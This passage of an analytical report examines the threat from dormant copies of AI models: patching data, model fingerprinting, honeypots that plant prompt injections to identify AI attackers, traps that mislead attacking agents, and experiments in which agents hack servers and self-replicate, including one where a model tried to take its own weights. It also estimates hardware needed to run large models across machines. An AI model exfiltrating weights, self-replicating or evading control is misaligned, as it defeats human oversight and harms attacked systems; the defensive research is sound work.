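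Schneier concludes that such restrictions favour attackers and that all attempts to control access are futile. The case supports the narrower conclusion that restrictions remove some of the defender's lead. Hugging Face lost access to the strongest tools when it most needed them, but it had a capable substitute, and any defender can download the newest open-weight models, which are still newer than most stored copies. Whoever restarts an old copy, by contrast, can strip out its safeguards.

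Access has since widened. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) sets out three levels of access for vetted defenders. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, the next adds authorised test attacks, and the highest is for organisations that test systems such as power grids. The document also confirms that the company's generally available models block most cyber work.

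Anthropic tested how much the access levels matter by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack tasks, five times each. For users without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the lowest level they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that at the middle level they blocked none, and the model completed 34. These tasks measure attack skills, so the results overstate what an ordinary defender loses. Anyone can still use the general models to review code, look for flaws in their own source code and patch known problems.

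Approval should take a few days for the lowest level and perhaps a few weeks for the middle level. That is fast enough for a company that plans ahead, but too slow for one that first applies during a break-in. A small hospital may qualify but gain nothing if it has nobody to fill in the application or act on what the model finds.

### Publishing a flaw before everyone has fixed it

People who find a software flaw usually report it privately to the maker and publish it after a deadline, which pressures the maker to fix it. Anthropic will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws it reports from January 2027 onwards. The deadline for other flaws will be 45 days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will wait 30 days before it releases the full technical details, down from 45.

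Shorter deadlines make sense if other models are about to find the same flaws, but they also mean some flaws will become public before a fix exists. Anthropic already holds reports of serious flaws that have passed the old 90-day limit, and it has given the maintainers 30 more days before it publishes them. It will negotiate longer timetables for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

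An old model has to discover a secret flaw for itself, but once the flaw is published, it only needs to understand the description. Even a model trained before publication may therefore be able to use the flaw. A patch reveals much the same information, because an attacker can compare the software before and after the change to see what the maker repaired. The patch protects users who install it, but its release puts other users at greater risk for a time.

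Most vulnerable machines used to be unpatched when an exploit appeared. *The Attack of the Clones*, a 2015 study, found that a median of at most 14% had the patch by then. Patching was much faster with automatic updates and among users who worked in security. Some computers remained vulnerable after an update because several programs contained the same faulty code and the owner had patched only one. Others still had an old version of a program on the disk, where an attacker could start it.

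The 14% figure is more than ten years old, and automatic updating has spread since then. But AI has shortened the time an attacker needs to build an exploit. It has also increased the number of patches, so organisations that were already behind on their updates now have more to install. One 2026 release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

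### Why early patching data mislead

A common way to describe the speed of patching is a half-life, the time in which half of the exposed machines receive the fix. One half-life is enough only if all machines behave alike. Suppose instead that 90% of them have a half-life of 30 days, because they update automatically or have attentive owners, while the other 10% have a half-life of three years. After *t* days, the share still exposed is:

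0.9 × 2^(−*t*/30) + 0.1 × 2^(−*t*/1095)

| Time since the fix | Still exposed, two groups | Still exposed, single 30-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 55% | 50% |
| 90 days | 21% | 13% |
| 1 year | 8% | 0.02% |
| 3 years | 5% | practically none |
| 10 years | 1% | practically none |

An analyst who measured only the first month would see exposure fall to 55% and calculate a half-life of about 35 days. Projecting that over a year gives an exposure of 0.07%, less than a hundredth of the real figure. The slow group is very hard to detect in the first month, when it shrinks by only 0.2% of all machines. After about 98 days it makes up most of the machines still exposed, and from then on its half-life mainly determines how fast exposure falls.

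Faster patching by the attentive owners hardly helps in the long run. If their half-life fell from 30 days to three, exposure after a year would still be about 8%. Halving the slow group's half-life would lower it to 6%. Moving half of the slow machines into the fast group, for instance by switching on automatic updates, would lower it to 4%. Machines that nobody will ever update form a third group, and exposure can't fall below their share of all machines.

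The curve also tracks only one flaw, and new ones keep appearing. If makers disclosed one serious flaw a month in the software on these machines, a machine in the fast group would average between one and two unpatched flaws, and a machine in the slow group would eventually average about 50. Patching removes the flaws that an old model knew about when it was stored, but the total number open to attack falls only if new flaws appear more slowly or owners install fixes faster.

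### Conficker's slow disappearance

The numbers in the example are invented, but there are six years of real data on a computer worm called Conficker. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. In January 2009, a third of all machines still lacked the patch. Defenders took control of the internet addresses that the worm contacted for instructions, which cut off its creators and let researchers count the infected machines that kept trying to connect.

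*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used these records to measure the clean-up in 62 countries. Infections typically kept rising until late 2010, two years after the patch, because the worm was still spreading to unprotected machines. They then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. The median country lost 37% of its infections a year, a half-life of about a year and a half. The slowest countries lost 23% a year and the fastest more than 50%. Nearly a million machines still carried the worm after six years, although its creators had long since abandoned it.

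This fits the idea that owners fall into two groups, one that patches quickly and one that patches slowly. Owners who patched quickly mostly never caught Conficker, so most infected machines belonged to the slow group from the start, and their number fell along a single curve. A three-year half-life for the slow group is pessimistic, since it is twice the median for Conficker and slightly longer than Conficker's half-life in the slowest countries.

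Conficker is an imperfect guide to patching because Asghari and colleagues counted infections, not missing updates. The worm switched off Windows updates and blocked security websites, which made infected machines harder to repair than ordinary neglected ones. It could also reinfect a cleaned network. But most of the infected machines were on the networks of consumer internet providers, and people replace home computers fairly often, while industrial and medical equipment can stay in use much longer.

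Several countries ran national centres that told internet providers which customers had infections and offered free removal tools, but their clean-up rates were not measurably better than other countries'. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer did anything. If so, that was a mistake, because the same neglect left machines open to other attacks. About 15% of the internet addresses with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous infection, also appeared in the Conficker records, or 6% when the researchers compared the lists day by day. Providers could use the same reasoning to ignore an old flaw whose only likely user is an AI model that nobody is running.

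## How defenders can recognise and disrupt a model they already know

Patching protects the systems that an old model might attack, but defenders can also exploit weaknesses in the model itself. Anyone who holds the same weights can run the model thousands of times on a private network, record how it behaves and test traps on it. This gives defenders a fixed-opponent advantage, because the dormant copy learns nothing in the meantime.

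In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) describe how such a rehearsal can work. They used Claude Opus 5 to design decoy servers and had AI agents attack them. After each attack, they asked the agent why it had acted as it did and whether it suspected a trap, then used the answers to improve the decoy. A defender who expects trouble from a particular old model could question a copy of that model in the same way.

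The advantage has limits even when defenders hold an exact copy. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same weights can act differently on every run. Defenders therefore learn the model's tendencies rather than its exact moves. The harness can also change, including the instructions it gives the model. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent recognised freely available decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions described the clues, and in 19% when they did not. An agent with old weights can therefore still have new information about traps.

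### Finding stored copies

The simplest way to find a stored model is to compare file hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never share one. A company that hosts AI models could check each upload against a list of hashes from dangerous models, with almost no false alarms. But any change to the weights, even a routine conversion to another format, produces a different hash. Defenders also need access to the file, so the method can work on a public website but can't find copies on disks stored offline.

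Fingerprints are meant to help defenders recognise altered copies too. Some developers plant one by training the model to give odd answers to secret questions. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes an earlier scheme with 1,024 such questions. For example, the model answers "Deutsch" when asked for the official language of Germany. If a suspect model gives enough of the expected answers, it probably descends from the marked one.

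Other fingerprints rely on traits that a model acquired in ordinary training. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses patterns connected with how a model refuses requests. In one test, the method matched all 76 altered models to the right one of six original families. This was easier than a real search, though, because every model belonged to one of those families. Eight independently trained models showed almost no similarity to one another, which suggests that the method can also tell unrelated models apart.

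In a real search, most files would be unrelated to the model defenders are looking for. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) therefore measures both the share of true descendants a method recognises and the share of unrelated models it wrongly flags. Suppose a hosting company checks a million models, ten of which descend from a rogue one. If the method wrongly flags 0.1% of unrelated models, the company gets about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

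Compression does little damage to the better fingerprints. The planted fingerprint in *FPEdit* (2025) survived storage at lower numerical precision almost perfectly and stayed above 90% after moderate pruning. It weakened when the researchers merged the model's weights with another model's. Retraining can do more harm. In tests in *PREE* (2025), large-scale retraining almost erased two earlier kinds of planted fingerprint, while the newer kind kept a success rate above 50%. That may be enough to recognise the model, since a defender can ask many secret questions and an unrelated model should rarely give the expected answers.

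Defenders can recognise a model's descendants more reliably if they keep altered versions of the model as well as the original. *SRAF* (2025) uses calculated texts that draw a recognisable response from a known model and its descendants. Texts calculated from the original alone worked on one heavily modified descendant 8% of the time, compared with 60% for texts calculated from several related models.

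Fingerprints that depend on a model's answers only work if somebody can question the model. A defender can do this if a website offers the suspect model to the public, or if the police seize a disk and run the model on it. But a server's owner can't question an agent that is breaking into the server.

### Recognising a model during an attack

The owner of a server under attack sees only the requests and commands that reach it. To learn more, the owner can set up a decoy, often called a honeypot, which looks valuable but has no legitimate users, so any visit to it is suspicious.

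Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, used decoy servers to look for AI attackers on the internet (Reworr and Volkov, 2024, *LLM Agent Honeypot*). The researchers put instructions for AI models in the servers' messages and files, a technique called prompt injection. Ordinary attack software would not understand the instructions, but an AI agent might follow them. A person might too, so the researchers also measured response times. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, too fast for someone reading and typing.

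In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight may have come from AI agents. That count is a poor guide to how many agents were active, because an agent that ignored the instructions would have looked like ordinary software. One attacker followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person.

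Prompt injection is now a poor way to identify newer models. When Pasquini and colleagues tried it on five recent models, no agent gave its real name in 30 attacks. All five models recognised the injected text as an attempt to manipulate them, and many agents concluded that the server was a trap.

The decoys identify an agent's model through what looks like a normal service. To get the fake passwords and keys they offer, the agent has to state which model it runs on and write short texts, such as a work log. A program then compares these texts with samples from known models and picks the closest match. The table shows how often the program picked the right model.

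| Evidence | 15 models | Six models | Same six, told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the agent gave | 84–90% | 95% | 8% |
| Writing style | 36–54% | 81% | 77% |
| Both | 90–92% | 100% | 79% |

Guessing among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so writing style helps identify a model but often points to the wrong one. The results for six models come from a single attack task that the stored samples already covered, which probably made recognition easier. The 79% also depends on a rule change. At first the program accepted any plausible name, and false names reduced its accuracy to 8%. Pasquini and colleagues then had it accept a name only if they held writing samples from that model. The new rule caught the false names easily because the researchers had chosen names of models outside their collection.

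Two of their other findings suggest that the method could work on old copies. First, the program's accuracy at identifying models by writing style fell by at most four percentage points when it was tested on a harness that was new to it, so a copy restarted years later with new software might still be recognisable. Second, adding a model to the collection takes only a few recorded attacks, and a defender who has the model's weights can generate as many as needed. But the program always picks the closest match, so it will misidentify a model that isn't in the collection unless the model states its own name.

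### Misleading an attacking agent

Once defenders recognise an attacking model, they may be able to disrupt it with misleading information. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) hid false statements in places where an AI agent would look, such as files, web pages and login messages. They told the agent that all known flaws had been fixed, pointed it to passwords that did not exist, or sent it from file to file in a circle.

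They tried these tricks on four models from 2024, each in three attack harnesses, and the average success rate was between 55% and 68%. They counted a false statement as a success when it entered the agent's notes, whatever the agent did next, so this rate is not the share of attacks they prevented.

In a more realistic test, a GPT-4o agent attacked 11 practice machines, three times each with the defences and three times without. With ten of the planted items on each machine, the agent did not break into any of them. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues call this 100% protection, but the agent had failed to get into four of the machines even without the defences, so only the other seven provide evidence that the defences helped.

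Some of the weaknesses the researchers found were specific to certain models. For example, a few rare strings of characters made Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produce nonsense. A defender with the weights can search for such strings in advance, and an unaltered copy will still have the weakness when someone restarts it. But most of the tricks were more general. The researchers developed them on GPT-4o, and they also worked on models from three other companies, so a defender can prepare for old models without knowing which one will attack.

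Attacking agents that expected these tricks also rejected harmless information. One version fell for fewer than 1% of the tricks but rejected 99% of harmless information, which made it useless. A more balanced version fell for 14% of the tricks and rejected 25% of harmless information. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculate that the balanced version would have a 78% chance of falling for at least one of ten tricks. This assumes that the tricks work independently, and the true figure would be lower if recognising one trick made the others easier to recognise.

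Because the tested models are old, these results are less informative about the newest agents but more relevant to dormant copies from 2024. Pasquini and colleagues describe deception as a depreciating asset, because every use makes a trick better known. But a trick stays new to a stored model unless the harness supplies information about it. Some tricks that no longer fool current models could still work on older ones, which gives defenders a reason to keep them.

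*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, concludes that decoys still fool AI attackers, but for different reasons than they fool people. It compares 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human testers. *Optional Traps* (2026) cautions that few studies compare decoys with a control group that has the same hardening. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of deception from that of fixing a real weakness.

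Ayzenshteyn and colleagues have published a free tool that plants the false information automatically, but a clinic that doesn't patch its software is unlikely to install it.

### Network activity and rented computers

A running model also leaves traces. The experimental AI worm built by Guan and colleagues contacted other machines through unusual network ports, installed its own login keys and tried the same passwords on one machine after another. Defenders can monitor the network for all three. The worm took about five days to reach half of the test network because it had to query its model hundreds of times for each target. That would give defenders more time than a conventional worm does, although Guan and colleagues expect the time to shrink as hardware and models become more efficient.

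They deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and they warn that a future attacker might leave different signs. Such signs come largely from the harness, so knowing the old weights helps defenders less with them than with writing style.

Heavy GPU use is another possible sign. The owner of a hijacked office computer might notice that its graphics card is always busy. But in a data centre that rents out GPUs for AI work, a rogue model's calculations may look like any other customer's.

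Companies that rent out computers can check who their customers are. These checks can expose a fake business or a person whom another provider has banned, but they don't show which model the customer runs. They probably hinder a copy acting on its own more than a criminal with a valid passport, since an AI system has no legal identity and would need a human helper or forged documents. The checks only matter if most providers carry them out, and one participant in the 2024 debate had just rented powerful servers without being checked. A worm that steals its computing power avoids the checks.

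### When the advantage disappears

Defenders who never had the weights start at a disadvantage. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) distinguishes fingerprinting methods that need access to the original weights from those that need only the model's answers. Outsiders can use the second kind for as long as the developer offers the model to the public. They can also record the model's writing style when it attacks a decoy. But Pasquini and colleagues could include few commercial models in their tests, because the most capable ones refused to carry out the attacks. A stolen copy may no longer refuse. The developer is best placed to run the model without refusals and could give other defenders recordings of its attacks. Nobody can prepare this way for a model trained in secret.

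Changes made to a model before it is stored weaken the defenders' advantage, some more than others. Any change stops a hash from matching, but fingerprints often survive compression and sometimes survive retraining. Defenders would have to retest their traps, because retraining may have removed the weaknesses the traps exploit. They can download the altered version for testing if it is public. Otherwise, they can study only the model it was made from until the altered copy attacks someone who records the attack.

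Defenders can't check customers or scan hosted files when a model runs on private hardware, but decoys and false information still work if the model connects to a defended network. If a criminal instead runs an old model offline to write phishing messages and sends them by hand, the model never connects to a decoy and defenders see only the messages.

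## Competition from newer models

Newer models reduce the threat from an old copy without anyone intending it, even where nobody has set up decoys or fingerprints. They do the same paid work for less, so the old copy has more trouble paying for its own computing. They also give criminals a better tool, so the old copy adds less to the existing threat.

### Undercutting an old copy on price

As Segerie argued in 2024, an agent that earns more than its GPUs cost can keep running and pay for further copies. The forum post *The Agentic Clusterfuck* imagines large numbers of such agents, all running an open model just good enough to turn a modest profit. The post gives roughly a 35% chance of something like this happening in the next few years.

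One commenter replied that the value of labour is relative. An independent agent has to compete for work with company-owned copies that cost less to run. Any firm could therefore start a new AI worker for less than the independent agent needs to survive, even if both run the best model on the market. An old copy would do worse still, because its rivals also need less computing for the same work.

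*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast this disadvantage grows. It combined test scores with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given score in science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Hardware explains only a small part of this. The paper uses a 2024 estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year. It attributes a further factor of about three to more efficient models and methods, and a stored copy misses much of that improvement.

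Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $1 an hour to run and earns $2. If its running cost falls by 30% in a year while the pay for its work falls by a factor of five to ten, it will cost $0.70 an hour and earn $0.20 to $0.40. It will then lose money, even though it works as well as before.

The starting values matter less than one might expect. If *R* is what the model earns at first, *C* is what it costs and *p* is the factor by which pay falls each year, the model stops making a profit after *T* years:

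*T* = ln(*R*/*C*) / ln(0.7*p*)

| Yearly fall in pay | Earnings per hour after one year | Profitable for, if it first earns twice its cost | Profitable for, if it first earns ten times its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | $1.18 | 4 years | 13 years |
| 5 times | $0.40 | 7 months | 1.8 years |
| 10 times | $0.20 | 4 months | 1.2 years |
| 31 times | $0.06 | 3 months | 9 months |

The top and bottom rows use Gundlach and colleagues' results for the weakest and strongest groups of models on a test of difficult science questions. A model that was at the frontier when it was stored therefore loses its market fastest. A small, cheap model could stay profitable for years if it had paying customers to begin with.

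The example's weakest assumption is that pay falls as fast as the price of a test score, which would require customers who can easily switch to a cheaper model. Of the three tests, programming is probably the closest to work an agent could sell, and the estimated price fall there is a factor of 4.7 a year. But that estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its range of uncertainty includes the possibility that the price didn't fall. The hardware figure is also a little unclear, but the 2024 estimate of 30% more performance per dollar would lower the cost to $0.77 instead of $0.70, which hardly changes the result.

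Prices for AI work might also stop falling. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the supply of computing. A shortage would help keep up the pay for AI work, but it would also raise GPU rents. GPU owners would rent to the highest bidder, which would rarely be an old model.

### Stolen computers and crime

A copy that runs on stolen computers has almost no running costs, so it makes a profit even if it earns only $0.20 an hour. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) cites a 2024 figure of ten days for the median time a company takes to detect an intrusion. In ten days, the old model in the example would earn $48 to $96 from a hijacked machine. It would still profit if breaking in costs less than that, which might be possible for a copy that finds many neglected machines.

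Stolen computing can keep an old copy running for longer, but its pay would still fall. After another year, the same ten days would bring in only about $5 to $19. Whoever controls the hijacked machine could earn more by running a newer open-weight model on it, which gives them a reason to replace the old copy.

Crime can bring in money that doesn't depend on the going rate for AI work. A hospital that pays a ransom to recover its records, for example, pays according to what the records are worth to it. Suppose an old copy extracts $5,000 from one victim for every 1,000 hours it runs. It earns $5 an hour at a cost of $0.70, so it would lose money only if it found victims less than about one-seventh as often.

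Participants in the forum discussion disagreed about whether rogue AIs would face competition in crime. The commenter who stressed the advantages of company-owned agents thought that cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would run their own models and corner the illegal market too. Another commenter pointed out that however many agents law-abiding businesses run, they will not use up the opportunities for scams and ransomware. The second argument seems stronger for ransomware. Rival criminals might reach the best victims first, but they don't lower the ransom by offering a cheaper service. As long as many potential victims remain undefended, an old copy can find some that nobody else has attacked.

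### A better tool for attackers

A Palisade Research experiment, which Air and colleagues published in May 2026, gives an idea of how quickly newer models improve as tools for attackers. Palisade prompted each model to break into a named server on an isolated network and set up a working AI model there. The tested model had to find a flaw in a web application, extract a login and take full control of the machine. It then had to copy the weights across, install the software to run them and start the new model. An attempt succeeded if the new model answered requests.

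All the models in the table attacked the same target, which the researchers had made easy to break into. It had a single simple flaw, a login stored where the models could reach it, and no firewall or intrusion detection.

| Model | Attempts | Took full control of the server | Set up a working model | Weights it copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% | Qwen3.5-122B |
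| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% | Qwen3.5-122B |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% | Qwen3.5-122B |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 47 | 64% | 19% | Its own |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 58% | 33% | Its own |

The Claude models run on their developer's servers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied the weights of an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their results measure how well they could install a model, not whether they could copy themselves. The percentages leave out attempts in which a model refused the task.

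The success rate of the Claude models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, but almost none of the improvement was in breaking in. Claude Opus 4 took control of the server every time but usually failed afterwards, obtaining the weights in only eight attempts. Opus 4.5 got much further with the installation, but the model it was installing usually didn't answer. The experiment shows that a newer model can be a far better tool while the older one remains just as dangerous to a poorly defended server.

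The comparison between Claude and Qwen is less exact because the Qwen models used a different harness, which started a second agent to do the copying, and Qwen3.6-27B had a smaller file to transfer. Its 33% success rate equals that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the two models may not be equally capable. Still, by the spring of 2026 anyone could download a model that completed this task much more often than a frontier model had a year earlier.

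Qwen3.6-27B also completed a chain of attacks across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy broke into the next machine and started another copy there. The chain reached the fourth machine in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. In separate tests of the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% in the first round, 9% in the second and 6% in the third, although the targets differed. At 6%, a copy would need an average of about 17 attempts to make one new copy.

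Those attempts need servers with GPUs that can run the model, and only a small share of servers on the internet have them. Air and colleagues expect that the main obstacle outside the laboratory will be finding ones that are both reachable and easy to break into. If newer self-spreading agents are looking for the same servers, an old copy also has to compete with them.

### How soon attackers can download an equal

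Criminals can't freely use the newest closed models, so a stolen or leaked frontier model can be better than anything else they have. It loses that advantage once somebody publishes an open-weight model of similar ability.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day from January to late May, its researchers found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. They allowed for uncertainty in the scores, which favours the open models. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The true lag may be longer still, since open models tend to do worse on tests their developers haven't seen. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

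The UK AI Security Institute's July report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks that tested single skills, but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 in simulated attacks on whole networks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability.

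A later comparison gives a slightly longer lag. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. These estimates are for the best open model, and others can be much weaker. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%.

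If downloadable models trail the frontier by four to seven months, a frontier model that has spent two years in storage is 17 to 20 months behind the best model an attacker can download. The newer model may also be cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated an average cost of $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6. This difference overstates the cost advantage over a stolen copy, because Anthropic's price includes its profit and a thief pays only for computing.

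Current open models also have abilities that would once have made a stolen model valuable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release. A criminal who could use a model like this would have little reason to run a stored copy of a two-year-old one.

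### When an old copy still adds something

Once a better model is free, an old copy usually adds nothing for a criminal choosing a single tool. It can still add a small threat when used alongside the better model, because a model with a higher score doesn't necessarily find everything a weaker one finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test by the security company A Security in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, but over three runs it was the only model to find all of them, including at least one that DeepSeek never found. The test had only 14 flaws in each practice system, and both models were new, so it doesn't show how much an old model would contribute.

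Restrictions on open releases would prolong the added threat from some stored models. Developers have done little to restrict these releases so far. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, a short delay compared with the lag between open and closed models.

If nobody released new open weights after 2026, attackers would still have every model already published, so stored copies of weaker models would still add little threat. But free models would no longer match a closed frontier model stolen in 2027 within months, so its added threat could last for years. Removing published models from download sites would also make the remaining copies more important. At present, destroying one person's copy of a public model changes nothing, because that person can download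 it again.

A stored model can also start out far ahead of any public model. AISI tested models of different generations on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake made the attack easier than AISI had intended. Even so, the result suggests that a lead of one model generation can determine whether an attack on a well-defended target succeeds.

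It is hard to predict how long such a lead will last. After comparing about fifteen cyber security tests, Epoch AI called Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, a major advance in building exploits. AISI cautioned that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat jumps of this size. But four months after Mythos Preview was announced, GLM-5.3 came close to it on one test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built 50 working exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview built 56.

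A lead in carrying out whole attacks may last longer than a lead in building exploits, which is only part of an attack. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attacks at least once in tests by the company Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the company had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model released eight months earlier.

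Unreleased models could keep their lead for longer. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says it is very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic have much better models internally than Z.ai does, and that American companies often take months to release a finished model. Estimates of the lag count from release, so if the lag is four to seven months, a thief who copied a model three months before its release would have a lead of seven to ten months. If open models keep catching up at the current rate, even that lead would disappear within a year, well before the copy could be called old.

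The remaining case concerns goals, because a less capable model can be more inclined to escape than a more capable one. Air and colleagues distinguish a model's ability to copy itself from its tendency to try. According to their summary of AISI's work, success on self-replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but AISI saw no model attempt to replicate spontaneously. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35–80% of trials after special training, compared with 0.5% without it.

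If a stored model persistently tries to avoid human control, newer models that do what their operators ask are no substitute for it as a rogue AI, so its added threat would be everything it could do if it got free. Competition from newer models would still make it harder for the stored model to earn money, but a copy could avoid much of that pressure by using stolen computers or committing crimes.

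This exception is weaker if people can easily give newer models the same goals. In Palisade's chain of attacks, the instruction to spread was a text prompt that each copy passed to the next, so the model didn't need a lasting goal of replicating. Anyone who wanted a self-spreading agent could give a similar prompt to the newest open model. An old rogue model could pass on its goals in the same way, since the Claude runs show that one model can install another on a machine it has broken into.

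## What cheaper computing does for an old model

Newer models make an old copy less useful, but the chips it runs on get cheaper every year. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of running the copy, lets it run on more kinds of machine and allows more attempts at each task for the same money. It doesn't give the model new skills, so a model that could not exploit a certain kind of flaw when it was stored still can't do so on a faster chip.

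### Running costs

Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of computing falls by 30% a year. If it keeps falling at that rate, a model that costs $1 an hour to run today will cost about 17 cents an hour in five years and 3 cents in ten. The pay for the model's work may fall faster, however.

The stock of chips is also growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026), the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Companies running newer models will use nearly all of this capacity. A restarted copy that keeps the same number of chips will have a shrinking share of the total, but it doesn't need a particular share to attack a clinic.

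### How much memory a model needs

Low prices only help if the operator can find hardware that holds the model. The memory it needs is roughly:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight + working memory

The working memory mostly holds intermediate results for the text the model has already processed, so it grows with the length of that text.

At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills 25 H100 chips of 80 gigabytes each. Compression to four bits rounds each weight to one of 16 values. Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes per weight for such models, slightly over half a byte because the file also stores scaling factors. The calculation is then:

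1,000 billion weights × 0.54 bytes = 540 gigabytes, and 540 / 80 = 6.75

Seven H100s can hold the compressed weights, and a server with eight has 100 gigabytes left for working memory. Rounding the weights to compress them makes the model slightly less accurate. Epoch AI warns that compressing weights to well below four bits each usually reduces quality a lot.

An agent may need more working memory than an ordinary chatbot. Epoch AI allows about 7 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens of text. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), agents built up 130,000 tokens before the software running them replaced the earlier part with a summary. At Epoch AI's rate, this would need more than 100 gigabytes, over three times the memory of the best gaming card of 2025. Some techniques reduce this, and an operator could also summarise earlier, but the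 agent would then lose details of what it had tried.

### Why home computers run new models instead of old ones

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a single top gaming card, then priced under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 6.3 months on a combined index of test scores and 12.4 months in users' ratings. As with larger open models, the real lag may be somewhat longer. Epoch AI has since updated its estimates for open models of any size, many of which are too large for a gaming card.

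The models that reach home computers within a year in this finding are new and much smaller, not the old frontier models themselves. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion weights. Even at four bits per weight, it would need about 970 gigabytes, or 31 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each, whereas a single card can hold a model of about 40 billion weights at most. LG's EXAONE 4.0, released in July 2025, has 32 billion weights and scored 74% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with GPT-4's 31% in 2023.

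The trend therefore reduces the added threat from large old models. Small models, however, already run on home computers, so a dormant copy will be easy to restart for as long as such machines exist.

A single gaming card will not be able to hold the largest old models any time soon. The memory on Nvidia's best gaming card grew from 24 to 32 gigabytes in the last generation, which took more than two years to arrive. If memory grew by a third with each new generation, it would take about 12 more generations before one card could hold GPT-4. Two cards are too few to establish a trend, but an operator who wants to run a large old model on gaming cards will probably have to split it across several.

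### Splitting a model across machines

A model's layers run one after another, so each machine can hold a few layers and send its results to the next. In his 2024 estimate for a ten-terabyte model on 20 servers, Wijk assumed that each machine would send about 32 kilobytes per token. A connection of one gigabyte per second could then carry about 30,000 tokens per second, though he assumed it would carry half that in practice. Greenblatt suggested a model size of five terabytes after four-bit compression, which would fit on 8 to 12 servers with eight H100s each.

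Both were guesses about future frontier models, and many stored copies are much smaller. Based on Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 needs 13 H100s to hold its weights, so two of these servers would be enough. Wijk gave no number for the untracked GPUs he described, but newer gaming cards make such a collection more useful, since GPT-4 needs 41 cards from the previous generation but 31 from the 2025 generation.

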